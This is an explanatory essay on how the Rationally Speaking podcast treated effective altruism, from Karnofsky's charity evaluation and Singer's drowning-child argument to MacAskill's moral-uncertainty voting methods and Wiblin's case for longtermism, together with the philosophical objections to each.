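# Effective altruism and moral philosophy on the Rationally Speaking podcast, 2010 to 2021

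## 2010 to 2014: a skeptics' podcast meets Karnofsky, Singer and Todd

Rationally Speaking was a podcast of long conversations about science, philosophy and reasoning that ran from 2010 to December 2021. It came out of scientific skepticism, a movement that tests popular, paranormal and pseudoscientific claims against evidence. The New York City Skeptics sponsored the show, which drew an audience interested in science and in bad arguments. The podcast also became an early outlet for effective altruism, a movement and set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to help others as much as possible.

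According to Julia Galef's account on the Rationally Speaking site, the show began as a joint project with Massimo Pigliucci, a philosophy professor at the City University of New York, and the two recorded in producer Benny Pollak's studio in Greenwich Village. Pigliucci left in 2015. 80,000 Hours' *Julia Galef on making humanity more rational, what EA does wrong* (2017) introduced Galef as the show's host since 2010 but did not mention Pigliucci. He co-hosted the first interviews on effective altruism, and he rejected the moral theory that the movement's critics most often attribute to it.

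Early episodes had dealt with other subjects, such as pseudoscience and the problem of deferring to experts, both of which Pigliucci also treated in the book *Nonsense on Stilts* (2010). Someone with no training in a field cannot check the experts' work and has to rely on indirect signs when experts disagree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman had listed five such signs in 2001: how well each side argues, how many other experts agree, what credentials each has, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. A donor choosing a charity is in much the same position, because the charity's staff know far more about its work than the donor does and have good reason to praise it.

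Four terms recur in the show's later episodes. Utilitarianism is the view that people should always maximise total well-being. Cause prioritization means comparing whole problems, such as malaria and nuclear war, to decide where extra effort does the most good. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's potential. Longtermism is the view that effects on the long-run future are a key moral priority today. The word "longtermism" did not yet exist when the three guests below came on to discuss charities, the duty to give, and careers.

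### Holden Karnofsky on judging charities

Karnofsky appeared on 3 July 2011, some months before the movement settled on a name. He had co-founded GiveWell, which investigates charities, in 2007 after several years in the hedge fund industry. According to the biography in *Holden Karnofsky at EA Global Reconnect*, he began co-developing GiveWell Labs, later the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in 2011.

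The page for Rationally Speaking's *Evidence-based philanthropy* (2011) lists the questions Karnofsky and the hosts discussed: whether large charities can be efficient, whether donors can learn anything from the share of a donation that goes to expenses, whether to give at home rather than abroad, whether microfinance works as well as claimed, and whether anyone can or should evaluate charities objectively. The page doesn't include their answers, but GiveWell was publishing its own in those years, and those answers form one argument.

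Comparing charities by overhead can favour the less effective one. Suppose one charity spends 95% of its income on a programme that cures a patient for every $1,000, and another spends 75% on a programme that cures a patient for every $100. A gift of $10,000 cures nine or ten people through the first charity and 75 through the second. The expense ratio favours the first because it measures where the money goes and ignores what the programme achieves.

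So the donor needs evidence about the programme itself, not just a plausible story, as microfinance shows. A borrower can repay on time and be no better off, so the high repayment rates that lenders to the poor pointed to don't show that the loans helped. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a randomized controlled trial in Hyderabad, India. They chose 52 of 104 neighbourhoods at random for new branches of a microlender, so that they could attribute later differences between the two groups to the branches. Over a year later, they found more business activity in the neighbourhoods chosen for branches, but no rise in average household consumption and no improvement in health, schooling or women's say in household decisions. These results fell well short of the claim that small loans lift people out of poverty.

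If the same money buys much more health in a poor country than in a rich one, then a donor who counts people equally should send it to the poor country. GiveWell's leading recommendation at the time was VillageReach, which worked to get vaccines to rural clinics in Mozambique, and GiveWell put the cost of saving a life this way at under $1,000. In 2012 GiveWell re-examined the data from the pilot project and concluded that the evidence for the project's effect was weaker than it had thought. This casts doubt on the estimate, but it reflects rather well on GiveWell's method that GiveWell published the correction itself.

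Karnofsky had his own doubts about such numbers. In an essay on GiveWell's blog in August 2011, six weeks after the episode, he argued that donors should not take estimates of expected value literally. (Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.) An estimate is itself a piece of noisy evidence, and a sensible person combines it with a prior, meaning what they would have believed before seeing it. If the prior and the estimate's error both follow bell curves, the combined judgment is an average in which each counts in proportion to its precision:

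$$\text{adjusted value} = \frac{m/s^2 + e/t^2}{1/s^2 + 1/t^2}$$

Here *m* is the prior's mean and *s* its standard deviation, while *e* is the estimate and *t* its typical error. Say a donor expects charities to do about 1 unit of good per dollar, give or take 1, and then reads that some project does 100. The adjusted value is about 2 if the typical error is 10, and about 1.01 if it is 100. This result depends heavily on assuming a bell curve. Someone who thinks that a few charities are hundreds of times better than the rest has a prior with a much longer tail, and should move much further towards the estimate.

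A further worry is that this approach favours whatever researchers can measure. They can test a vaccine in a trial, but they can't easily do the same for a campaign to change a law, which might do more good. GiveWell Labs partly addressed this, because Karnofsky set it up to consider opportunities of any kind, including those without the evidence that GiveWell normally required.

### Peter Singer and the drowning child

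GiveWell advises donors on where to give, but it does not claim that anyone must give. Singer, the Princeton philosopher, brought that claim to the podcast when the hosts interviewed him for episode 97, *Being a utilitarian in the real world* (24 November 2013). The directory Bookmate lists the episode at only 16 minutes 37 seconds.

Singer had first published his best-known argument in 1972, in "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". A passer-by sees a small child drowning in a shallow pond. Wading in will ruin an expensive pair of shoes. Nearly everyone thinks that the passer-by must wade in, and Singer asks what principle lies behind that judgment. In *The Life You Can Save* (2009) he laid the argument out in steps, which run roughly as follows:

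1. It is bad when people suffer and die for want of food, shelter or medical care.
2. If you can prevent something bad without giving up anything nearly as important, it is wrong not to do it.
3. By giving to aid agencies you can prevent such suffering and death, and give up nothing nearly as important.
4. So if you do not give, you are doing something wrong.

The pond example supports the second premise. The third is a factual claim, and GiveWell's research addresses it. The argument doesn't require utilitarianism. Someone who believes in rights, or who thinks it wrong to kill one person to save five, can accept all three premises, because the second requires people to help only when they would sacrifice little. William MacAskill, a later guest, took up the argument for people who are unsure which moral theory is right.

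Listeners criticized the analogy in the comments on *Peter Singer on Being a Utilitarian in the Real World* (2013), the Rationally Speaking blog post that announced the episode. One pointed out that the passer-by is the only person who can save the child, whereas millions of people could give to charity. Singer had addressed this objection in 1972, arguing that if other people are standing round the pond doing nothing, the child is still drowning and their inaction excuses nobody. That seems right, but it leaves open whether those who do help must also take on the share of those who don't.

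The same listener's more serious objection was that pond rescues are rare, while distant children in need number in the millions, so the reasoning could go on until the giver's life became impossible. Singer's principle does apply again after each gift, and in 1972 he accepted that on its strongest reading people should give until giving more would hurt them as much as it helped others. In 2009 he proposed a far milder public standard, starting at around 5% of income for the comfortably off and rising for the rich. He defended it as the level likely to raise the most money, which is a reason to ask people for that amount but doesn't refute the stricter duty.

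The listener's third complaint was that the rescuer can see the child survive, while a donor has to trust a chain of strangers. This uncertainty lowers the value of a gift but does not remove it. If a donation has a one in ten chance of saving a child, and the donor will hardly miss the money, the second premise still has considerable force. It would lose that force if aid did no good overall or did harm.

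Singer's broader reason for being a utilitarian was that the theory deals in things people understand. In Carnegie Council's *Ethics Matter* (2011), he said he found talk of human dignity or human rights much vaguer, because it is hard to establish whether someone has a given right but easy to see that less pain is better than more. Pigliucci disagreed with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results alone, and had devoted an instalment of a series on ethics to it, *On ethics, part II* (2011). One commenter recalled a dilemma that Pigliucci had put to consequentialists, in which your mother or your child is trapped in a burning building with an important person such as the President, and you can rescue only one. The case descends from one that William Godwin devised in 1793, and Godwin thought the more valuable person should be rescued first.

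Most people find that answer monstrous. A utilitarian can reply that a world in which parents love their own children contains more happiness than a world of impartial calculators, so even by utilitarian standards people should form such attachments and act on them. The British philosopher Bernard Williams answered that this gives the wrong reason for rescuing the right person. A man who rescues his wife because she is his wife *and* because morality permits rescuing wives in such situations has, Williams wrote, "one thought too many".

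Pigliucci apparently raised little of this with Singer, though he cannot have had much time in under 17 minutes. One listener wished he had pressed his criticisms more, and another complained that he had gone easy on Singer after attacking the author Sam Harris for a similar view.

The episode page also says that Singer's views of utilitarianism "have recently changed", without saying how. This probably refers to his move from preference to hedonistic utilitarianism. A preference utilitarian wants to satisfy as many desires as possible, and a hedonistic utilitarian wants the greatest surplus of happiness over suffering. These aims can differ. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger on a train, hoping that she recovers from an illness, and never hearing of her again. If she recovers, the desire is satisfied, but the person who had it is no happier. Singer held the first view for most of his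 career. As The One You Feed notes, he announced the second in *The Point of View of the Universe*, written with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and published in 2014, which fits the timing.

The listeners' comments suggest a second change in Singer's views, however. Listeners wrote that Galef asked about the gap between "is" and "ought", or how facts alone could tell anyone what to do. Singer reportedly answered that no one can bridge the gap, but that ethical claims can be true without it, as truths of reason somewhat like those of mathematics. This is moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and Singer had not always held it. He discussed his moves to realism and hedonism, and the same parallel to mathematics, in a later interview with the Future of Life Institute.

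Singer's move to moral realism and his move to happiness as the measure of what is good are connected. His early ethics came from R. M. Hare, for whom a moral judgment is a prescription that the speaker is willing to apply to everyone, whichever position the speaker might occupy. To test a judgment, one imagines being each person affected, with that person's desires, so desires are what count. Singer later came to agree with the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick that reason can grasp some moral truths directly, among them that one person's good matters no more than another's. If we can use reason in this way, we can also use it to ask what is good in itself, and satisfying desires no longer looks like the obvious answer. The November 2013 episode very probably covered the move to happiness, and there is better evidence that it covered the move to realism.

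One commenter was not persuaded by the comparison with mathematics. He argued that mathematicians can study both Euclidean and hyperbolic geometry without asking which is true, whereas a moral realist has to hold that one morality is correct. Singer could answer that both geometries rest on the same logic, and that his claim is about truths at that level. He would then need to show that impartial concern for everyone's good is as hard to deny as a rule of logic, and many careful people deny it.

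### Benjamin Todd on careers

Todd's episode, number 121, *Benjamin Todd on 80,000 Hours*, came out on 16 November 2014. He was co-founder and executive director of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. The name refers to the number of hours in a career of 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. According to the episode's summary, he and the hosts debated which heuristics should guide career choice, utilitarianism versus virtue ethics, and what "doing good" means.

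The advice that 80,000 Hours published at the time carried Karnofsky's question over from money to time. Its central idea was replaceability. When a hospital hires one doctor, it turns down another who would have treated most of the same patients. If the first would do 100 units of good in the post and the second 95, then taking the job adds 5, plus whatever the second doctor goes on to do elsewhere. Medicine looks less impressive by this measure than it does from the bedside, and Todd has stuck to the point: on EconTalk in 2026 he was still saying that being a doctor has a smaller impact than people think. The same reasoning favoured earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. A trader who gives away half a salary has probably displaced someone who would have given away very little, so nearly the whole donation is extra. (80,000 Hours later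 changed its emphasis.)

Nobody can do these sums properly for a whole career, so heuristics matter. Todd advised people to look for work that suited them, build up skills and connections early, and try several things before settling. He warned against starting from an existing passion, arguing that people's interests change and that satisfaction at work depends more on the work itself and on colleagues. A critic can fairly ask how much the replaceability sum adds to these heuristics. The sum is also fragile, because an able candidate who turns down medicine may leave a vacancy that nobody fills, and then all 100 units are lost.

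Virtue ethics starts with the character of the person who acts. Williams's test case, from 1973, is George, a chemist with a family to support who can have a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He hates the work, but if he refuses, a keener man will take the post and push the research along faster. By the replaceability argument, George should accept. Williams thought that any theory on which this was an easy decision neglected George's integrity, the fact that these are *his* years and his commitments. A utilitarian can answer that a person who does work he hates for decades usually does it badly or comes to like it, and that both are bad consequences. That reply gives utilitarians a reason to advise refusal in many cases, but it still treats George's character as just one more consequence to weigh.

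Pigliucci explains his side of the dispute in *Some thoughts on Effective Altruism*, in the newsletter figsinwintertime. He accepts that privileged people should devote resources to the global poor, and sees no sense in rejecting evidence when deciding where to give. But he rejects the utilitarianism because he is a Stoic, and Stoicism is a kind of virtue ethics. Todd would say that this is no obstacle. *Benjamin Todd on the core of effective altruism* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020) presents a version of effective altruism that includes no moral obligation to give, and under that version a Stoic who gives carefully already qualifies as an effective altruist.

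The philosopher Alice Crary argued in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021) that the instruction to do the "most good" itself assumes an abstract standpoint from which to rank outcomes, and so excludes views on which acting rightly means responding well to the situation at hand. If she is right, Pigliucci cannot adopt the method without the theory. Her objection applies most strongly to cause prioritization, where someone has to weigh malaria against nuclear war. It applies less to a donor who has already decided to fight malaria and wants to know which charity distributes more bed nets.

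Galef's position in 2014 is less clear, since the summary names the debate but not the sides. In practice, the difference between the hosts was how close each was to the movement. Galef had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that taught reasoning skills and drew many effective altruists to its workshops. By 2017 she was discussing the movement's mistakes with 80,000 Hours at Effective Altruism Global in San Francisco, the community's largest annual conference. Pigliucci kept to his original criticism that a person can want to help the poor, and to do it intelligently, without agreeing to maximise anything.

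## 2017: William MacAskill on acting under moral uncertainty

Singer and Pigliucci disagreed about which moral theory is correct, and philosophers aren't likely to settle that soon. William MacAskill came on the podcast to discuss what people should do in the meantime. He is an Oxford philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. He wrote his doctoral thesis on moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral view is correct rather than about the facts. Muehlhauser's *Will MacAskill on Normative Uncertainty* (2014) quotes MacAskill's example of the difference. We may not know how much pain animals feel, but even if we knew all the facts about animals, we might still not know whether they deserve moral concern.

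Galef, by now the only host, interviewed him for episode 181, *Moral uncertainty (Will MacAskill)* (2017), which came out on 2 April.

### From speeding to steak

MacAskill began with a driver who is tempted to speed. Say there is a 99% chance that speeding does no harm and saves a little time, worth +1, and a 1% chance of a terrible accident, worth −1,000,000. Driving normally is worth 0. The expected value of speeding is then

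$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-1{,}000{,}000) = -9{,}999.01$$

Speeding is a bad bet even though the driver will almost certainly cause no harm. On these values, it breaks even only when the risk falls to about one in a million.

MacAskill then applied the same reasoning to morality. A diner is choosing between a steak and a vegetarian risotto, and has a credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) of 10% that eating meat is seriously wrong. The diner thinks the steak is probably fine, much as the driver thinks the road is probably clear. Suppose the steak would be 1 unit more enjoyable, but eating it is 100 units bad if the moral worry is correct. The steak's expected value is then 1 − (10% × 100) = −9, against 0 for the risotto. The exact figures don't matter much as long as the possible wrong is far larger than the extra pleasure.

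MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue in *Moral Uncertainty* that a confident meat-eater shouldn't dismiss 10% as far too high, because ethics is hard, equally thoughtful people disagree about it, and people are generally overconfident. In psychology experiments, subjects who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. Researchers can't check moral beliefs the way they checked the answers in those experiments, but it would be odd if people were better calibrated about ethics than about everything else.

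It is less obvious that doubt about morality should work like doubt about roads. Moral truths, if there are any, are not a matter of chance, but neither is the thousandth digit of π, and someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the digit is a 7. MacAskill and colleagues also describe a woman called Sophie, who is sure that she must not eat a person but unsure whether a chicken counts as one. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different treatment, she would have to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems absurd.

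MacAskill applied the same reasoning to giving to the distant poor. Even people who reject Singer's argument about the drowning child should have some credence in its conclusion, and everyone agrees that giving is at least permissible, so giving looks like the safe choice. The book qualifies this argument, because there may also be a reason to spend the money on oneself or one's family. GiveWell estimated at the time that about $3,200 would save a young child's life. MacAskill and his colleagues think it would be wrong to refuse to spend $3,200 to rescue a drowning child, even if the money only removed a one in ten chance that the child would drown. If so, the reason to give if Singer is right is at least ten times as strong as the reason to keep the money if he is wrong, and anyone with a credence of 10% in his conclusion should give. MacAskill and his colleagues are much less sure that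 refusing would be wrong if the chance were one in a hundred, so someone with a credence below 1% may be free to keep the money.

They call this argument very rough, and it covers only a single gift. Each further gift is a greater sacrifice for the giver, so the reason to keep what is left grows stronger. The method therefore does not necessarily require as much as Singer's strictest principle.

MacAskill also uses the example of abortion, where reasoning about moral uncertainty can easily mislead. Someone who thinks abortion is permissible, but isn't certain, has to allow for the chance that it is a grave wrong. They also have to take into account that carrying an unwanted pregnancy is a heavy burden, and that on some views it would be a serious wrong to make a woman bear it. Considering only the first possibility would make the answer look simple. The book criticizes earlier writers for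 applying moral uncertainty to practical questions too simply.

All of this assumes that people can be mistaken about morality, and Galef asked MacAskill what it would mean to be wrong about one's values. He answered in terms of idealised reflection, on which people are wrong about their values if they would give them up after thinking them through under ideal conditions, with the relevant facts and arguments in view. This answer has the advantage of not requiring Singer's moral realism, since the standard is what the person would come to think. But reflection might not lead a person to a single conclusion. If someone would end up a utilitarian after hearing the arguments in one order and a Kantian after hearing them in another, idealised reflection doesn't determine which of the two they should be uncertain about.

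### Pascal's Wager and theories with infinite stakes

Galef and MacAskill discussed how multiplying a modest probability by an enormous stake resembles Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth living as a believer. The steak case is less extreme, because 10% is not a tiny credence and the wrong involved is finite. Brian Weatherson, a philosopher who rejects MacAskill's whole approach, says he is "deeply sceptical" of anyone who expects us to act on their view as soon as we grant it a non-zero chance. MacAskill and his colleagues agree with him about that, but say the fault lies in applying the method carelessly.

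Even so, a moral view with a credence of one in a million could determine what someone should do if it made the stakes high enough. Ordinary expected value reasoning has the same weakness, for example when someone promises a vast reward at tiny odds. The problem remains, but critics can't treat it as unique to moral uncertainty.

Absolutist views make the problem worse. An absolutist about lying holds that no amount of good can justify a lie. The natural way to include this view in an expected value calculation is to count a lie as infinitely bad. One per cent of minus infinity is still minus infinity, so a person with 1% credence in this view could never lie, even to save a city. If they also had a little credence in a view that absolutely forbade telling the truth in that situation, both options would have an expected value of minus infinity, and the calculation couldn't rank them.

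Other theories are hard to include in the sum because nobody knows how to compare their stakes. A theory of rights forbids killing one person to save fifty, and utilitarianism requires it, but there is no obvious way to tell whether more is at stake under one theory than the other. Under some theories, there may not even be an answer to how much worse one act is than another. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that Kant's ethics ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but that within his theory it makes no sense to ask whether the first gap is bigger than the second.

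### Putting moral theories to a vote

MacAskill proposed treating moral theories as voters. Each theory ranks the options and gets votes in proportion to the person's credence in it. In the episode, he imagined someone with 1% credence in an absolutist view, 59% in utilitarianism and 40% in virtue ethics. The absolutist view would get 1% of the votes, however terrible a lie is according to that view, and the person wouldn't have to compare its stakes with those of utilitarianism.

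For such cases, he and his co-authors defend a rule called the Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. With three options, a theory's first choice gets 2 points, its second choice 1 and its last choice 0, and tied options share their points. The credences below are MacAskill's, but the options and rankings are made up for this report. Suppose option A involves a lie and does the most good, while B and C involve no lie.

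| Moral view | Credence | Ranking | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 59% | A, then B, then C | 118 | 59 | 0 |
| Virtue ethics | 40% | B, then C, then A | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Absolutist | 1% | B and C tied, then A | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 100% | | 118 | 140.5 | 41.5 |

B wins, although the view with 59% of the credence ranks A first. B does well because utilitarianism ranks it second and virtue ethics ranks it first, while views with 41% of the credence rank A last. The absolutist view makes almost no difference.

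However, the result depends on C, even though nobody was going to choose it. If C becomes unavailable, a first choice is worth 1 point and a last choice 0, so A beats B by 59 points to 41. This changes the answer to whether to lie. MacAskill and colleagues list this among the objections to the Borda count but keep the rule.

People could avoid voting among theories altogether by following whichever theory they find most likely. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a version of this rule in 2014. One difficulty is how to count theories. Under this rule, someone with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a theory that forbids killing should kill one person to save ten. If she then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and splits her 60% evenly between them, the other theory has the largest share and she should not kill. Gustafsson and Torpman replied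 that two versions count as one theory if the person is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. But that test splits almost every theory into many versions, each with very little credence. A person could be 98% confident that benefits to the worse off matter more, divide that confidence evenly among 98 formulas for how much more, and have to follow a version of utilitarianism that she thinks only 2% likely.

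A medical case in the book raises a more basic objection. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman, Anne, and a chimpanzee, Charlotte. If Anne gets the whole vial, she survives with a welfare of 50. If Charlotte gets it, she recovers completely, with a welfare of 100. If Susan splits the drug, each has 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's and that it doesn't count at all. Giving the whole vial to either patient therefore has an expected value of 50, while splitting it has an expected value of 0.5 × 49 + 0.5 × 98 = 73.5. Splitting seems sensible, even though Susan knows it is slightly wrong whichever view is true. But she could never choose it if she had to follow one of the two theories.

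The book settles on a method that depends on how much information the theories provide. It uses the term choiceworthiness for the strength of the reasons, according to a theory, for choosing an option. Where theories give sizes on a common scale, people should maximise expected choiceworthiness:

$$EC(A) = \sum_i C(T_i) \times CW_i(A)$$

Here *C*(*T*ᵢ) is the person's credence in a theory and *CW*ᵢ(*A*) is the choiceworthiness of option *A* according to that theory. When theories measure how much better one option is than another but share no scale, the book rescales them so that the options vary equally in choiceworthiness on each theory, then adds up the results as before. It uses the Borda count for theories that only rank the options.

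Later critics have mostly attacked the second and third parts of this scheme. In *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory* (2022), Gustafsson himself argued that the rule he had once defended can lead a person through a series of choices that is worse than the alternative according to every theory they take seriously, and that the Borda count and the rescaling method have the same fault. For example, suppose a person gives a third of their credence to each of three theories, votes according to those theories, and faces three yes-or-no choices in turn. Each "yes" is a gain of 1 according to two of the theories and a loss of 3 according to the other, and a different theory is in the minority each time. Yes wins each vote by two to one. But the three yeses together are a net loss of 1 according to every theory, so the person should have said no throughout. A defender can reply that people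 should vote on whole plans, not single choices, because three yeses would then be worse than three noes according to every theory. But people would then have to foresee their choices a long way ahead.

Christian Tarsney noted in 2021 that people usually have credence in theories of different kinds at once, some that assign sizes to the differences between options and some that only rank them. He found drawbacks in every way of combining the two kinds. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt tried replacing the vote with a model of bargaining between theories. In their 2023 paper they found that bargaining was somewhat less likely to let an improbable theory with huge stakes dominate the decision, but they tentatively concluded that maximising expected choiceworthiness was still better. The driver's sum, which MacAskill began with, has therefore held up better than the methods for cases where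 the sum is impossible. Those cases are common, since many people have some credence in a theory like Kant's.

### Just doing what is right

Weatherson and the Princeton philosopher Elizabeth Harman think none of these methods is needed. In their view, people should do what is in fact right, and their doubts about ethics do not change what is right. Galef and MacAskill dismissed this view quickly, but there are serious arguments for it.

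Harman's argument concerns blame. A nurse who gives a patient poison from a mislabelled bottle may care about the patient as much as anyone could. But if a man does something cruel because he sincerely believes it is his duty, most of us don't think his sincerity excuses him. For Harman, believing that such an act is required is itself a way of caring too little about what makes it wrong. If what people ought to do depended on their moral credences, this man would apparently be doing what he ought to do.

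Weatherson's main argument is that good people are motivated by concern for things like suffering, promises and honesty. Someone who avoids an act only because it might be "wrong", without caring why, seems to care about a label, which Weatherson regards as a kind of fetishism. He also gives an example about self-interest. Bob can stop at an art gallery on the way home. He won't enjoy the art, and he thinks it unlikely, though possible, that seeing beauty is good for him in itself. He would lose nothing by going. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake if he just walks home.

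MacAskill and colleagues reply that Bob gives something up by visiting, since he could have spent the time on something he enjoys. If instead he had two equally quick routes home and only one went past beautiful buildings, they think he should take that one. On motives, they say a conscientious person cares both about suffering and about whether she is acting rightly, since otherwise she would have no reason to change when she discovered she had been wrong. They excuse Susan because she did her best to find out what was right, which the cruel man may not have done.

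Their best argument against Harman and Weatherson is probably a further variation on Susan's story, in which she can pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who has thought for years about the moral standing of chimpanzees. Buying the letter seems obviously sensible. But the right act is to keep the $5 and give the drug to Anne if only human welfare counts, or to Charlotte if chimpanzees count equally. Someone who says only that Susan should do what is right therefore has to say that she should not buy the letter.

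Harman and Weatherson could accept that Susan should, in some sense, buy it, but deny that this sense has anything to do with morality. MacAskill and colleagues allow for this. They say it is less important whether the advice is a matter of morality or rationality, and use the neutral word "appropriate". This makes their position easier to defend but also weaker, because a person who ignores such advice may have done nothing morally wrong.

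The regress problem gives their opponents a stronger objection. If people need a rule for when they are unsure about morality, they can also be unsure about that rule and need another, and so on. MacAskill admitted in the episode that he had not solved this. The book answers that nobody can actually be uncertain at infinitely many levels, and that people should follow the rule at the first level where they have no doubts. It concedes that this gives no answer to someone who doubts the whole approach, but says that any theory must contain some rule that applies to people whether they believe it or not.

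Weatherson can accept this point and ask why the rule that binds everyone shouldn't be morality itself. Tarsney has since argued that the only such rule should be one of rationality, roughly that people should act in line with their own beliefs about what they ought to do. This allows MacAskill's project to continue, but it means that even people who doubt the rule are bound by it.

### Galef, Sandel and Haidt

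Galef later had a deep moral disagreement of her own with the Harvard philosopher Michael Sandel. In episode 247, *The moral limits of markets / The problem with meritocracy (Michael Sandel)* (2020), they argued about human dignity and consensual cannibalism. Sandel's book *Justice* (2009) describes a real case in which a German man advertised for someone willing to be killed and eaten, and found a volunteer. People who judge acts by consent and by harm to others find it hard to say what was wrong with this. Those who believe, as Sandel does, that some acts degrade people even when everyone involved agrees to them can explain what was wrong, but their explanation relies on the idea of dignity that Singer had found too vague.

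Ten weeks later, in Rationally Speaking's *Understanding moral disagreements (Jonathan Haidt)* (2021), episode 252, Galef asked the social psychologist to help her understand the dispute. Haidt compares moral intuitions to taste buds. Outside the Beltway's *Why Moral Persuasion is So Hard* quotes him from the transcript and gives his list: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty as a likely sixth. Haidt argues that liberals rely mostly on care, fairness and liberty, while conservatives draw on all six. The two sides often mean different things by the same words. Disgust at cannibalism would belong under sanctity, which might explain why appeals to dignity matter much more to some people than to others.

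Psychologists have questioned how well the data support this theory. Even if it is correct, it explains why people have a conviction without showing whether the conviction is true. Haidt's own view of law would not satisfy Sandel either. Haidt calls it Durkheimian utilitarianism, after the sociologist Émile Durkheim. He thinks legislators should judge by consequences but recognise that people need groups and something to hold sacred. On this view dignity matters because people need it, whereas Sandel thinks an act can violate dignity whether or not anyone minds.

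Galef recommends the Haidt episode to new listeners as one where she tries "to wrap my mind around different views on morality". Under MacAskill's method, she would give Sandel's view some credence, since a careful philosopher holds it, and probably count its ranking of the options as a vote, since it has no common scale with hers. But she can only do that if she understands the view well enough to say how it would rank options that Sandel has never discussed.

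## 2019 to 2021: which causes to choose and what evidence to trust

Someone who uses MacAskill's methods to handle uncertainty between moral theories still has to choose a problem to work on. In early 2019, Rob Wiblin, then director of research at 80,000 Hours, explained on episode 226 how the organisation's advice had changed since Todd's visit in 2014. It now put less weight on earning to give and on starting at a large company to gain experience. It wanted more people to do research and policy work on global catastrophic risks. By then a few very rich donors had committed more money to the movement's causes than its organisations could readily spend, so 80,000 Hours thought skilled people were scarcer than donations.

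80,000 Hours had changed its ranking of causes earlier. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, it concluded in 2016 that, on its baseline assumptions, work on risks from AI was over a thousand times more promising than work on health in developing countries, its lowest-rated area. Todd explains the reasoning behind the change in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*. The world's poorest people are about 20 times poorer than poor Americans, so money should go about 20 times as far among them, and choosing the best health programmes might multiply the good done by another five. After finding this hundredfold difference by comparing causes, he and his colleagues looked for more, first in helping factory-farmed animals and then in helping future generations.

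Wiblin distrusted fields where the evidence was already strong. Once researchers have shown that something works, governments and foundations tend to pay for it, leaving newcomers no easy gains. Strong evidence can therefore be a sign that a problem is crowded. This is a good reason to look at neglected problems, but not to leave well-studied ones. Researchers had shown by the 1990s that insecticide-treated bed nets save children's lives, yet more than 20 years later GiveWell could still find places without enough nets. The families who need them can't pay, and they don't vote in the countries that could. A field may also have few people and little evidence because nothing works there.

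### The case for longtermism

Wiblin began his argument for longtermism by claiming that most consequences of what people do now lie in the future, because there is so much more future than present. Using deliberately simple arithmetic, Todd calculates that the next 100 million years would hold a million generations at one per century. He also asks whether leaving broken glass in a forest is any less bad if a child steps on it in 100 years rather than today, and most people say no.

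The size of the future matters only if people can foresee some of their effects on it. Most of those effects are unpredictable, but Wiblin argued that a few outcomes are predictable because they last. Extinction is permanent, and a dictatorship with good enough surveillance and no rivals might never fall.

He then argued that people now threaten themselves more than nature does. Humans have lived through hundreds of thousands of years of asteroids, volcanoes and disease, so these are unlikely to finish them off in any one century. Nuclear weapons have no such record. Wiblin thought the chance of a nuclear war in a given year was nearer 1 in 1,000 than 1 in a million. Over a century, the first figure adds up to nearly 10%, and the second to 1 in 10,000. (Such a war would not necessarily kill everyone, so the risk of extinction is smaller.)

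He wanted people to build safety technology before the dangerous technology it protects against, or at least alongside it. His example was the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s. The locks don't help a country attack another, so even its enemies benefit from them.

The philosopher David Thorstad has since found a difficulty in the arithmetic. Suppose each century of human life has value *v*, and every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. People who survive this century can then expect a total value of *v*/*r*, counting this century. If they cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks alone, the gain is

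$$f r \times \frac{v}{r} = f v$$

If the risk is the same every century, removing all of this century's risk is worth one century of life, however high the risk was, because the dangers of later centuries remain. The enormous values that longtermists talk about require the risk to fall steeply later on. If it dropped from 10% this century to 1 in 10,000 in every later one, removing this century's risk would be worth about 1,000 centuries. This limit applies less to Wiblin's example than to most, since a good lock can go on working. Halving a 10% risk in every century, rather than only this one, raises the expected future from 9 centuries to 19.

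Other critics deny that it is a loss if future people never exist. This view removes most of the value of preventing extinction, but doesn't affect the case of the dictatorship, whose victims would exist. It may not change the practical advice much. 80,000 Hours thinks that risks from AI and pandemics would plausibly still be the top priorities for someone who cared only about people alive today, provided that transformative AI arrived by about 2030.

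### Targeted and broad efforts

Galef objected that most past progress came from people who were curious, wanted to make money or had a practical problem to solve, rather than from people trying to help humanity. If so, supporting science, education and good government in general might be better than trying to prevent particular catastrophes. The philosopher Nick Beckstead had earlier called these the broad and targeted approaches to shaping the far future.

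Wiblin replied that very few people have ever set out to do the most good for humanity, so they would account for little of its progress even if they were unusually good at it. If one person in 10,000 has this aim, and each is 100 times as likely as anyone else to make a major contribution, they will still make only about 1% of the contributions.

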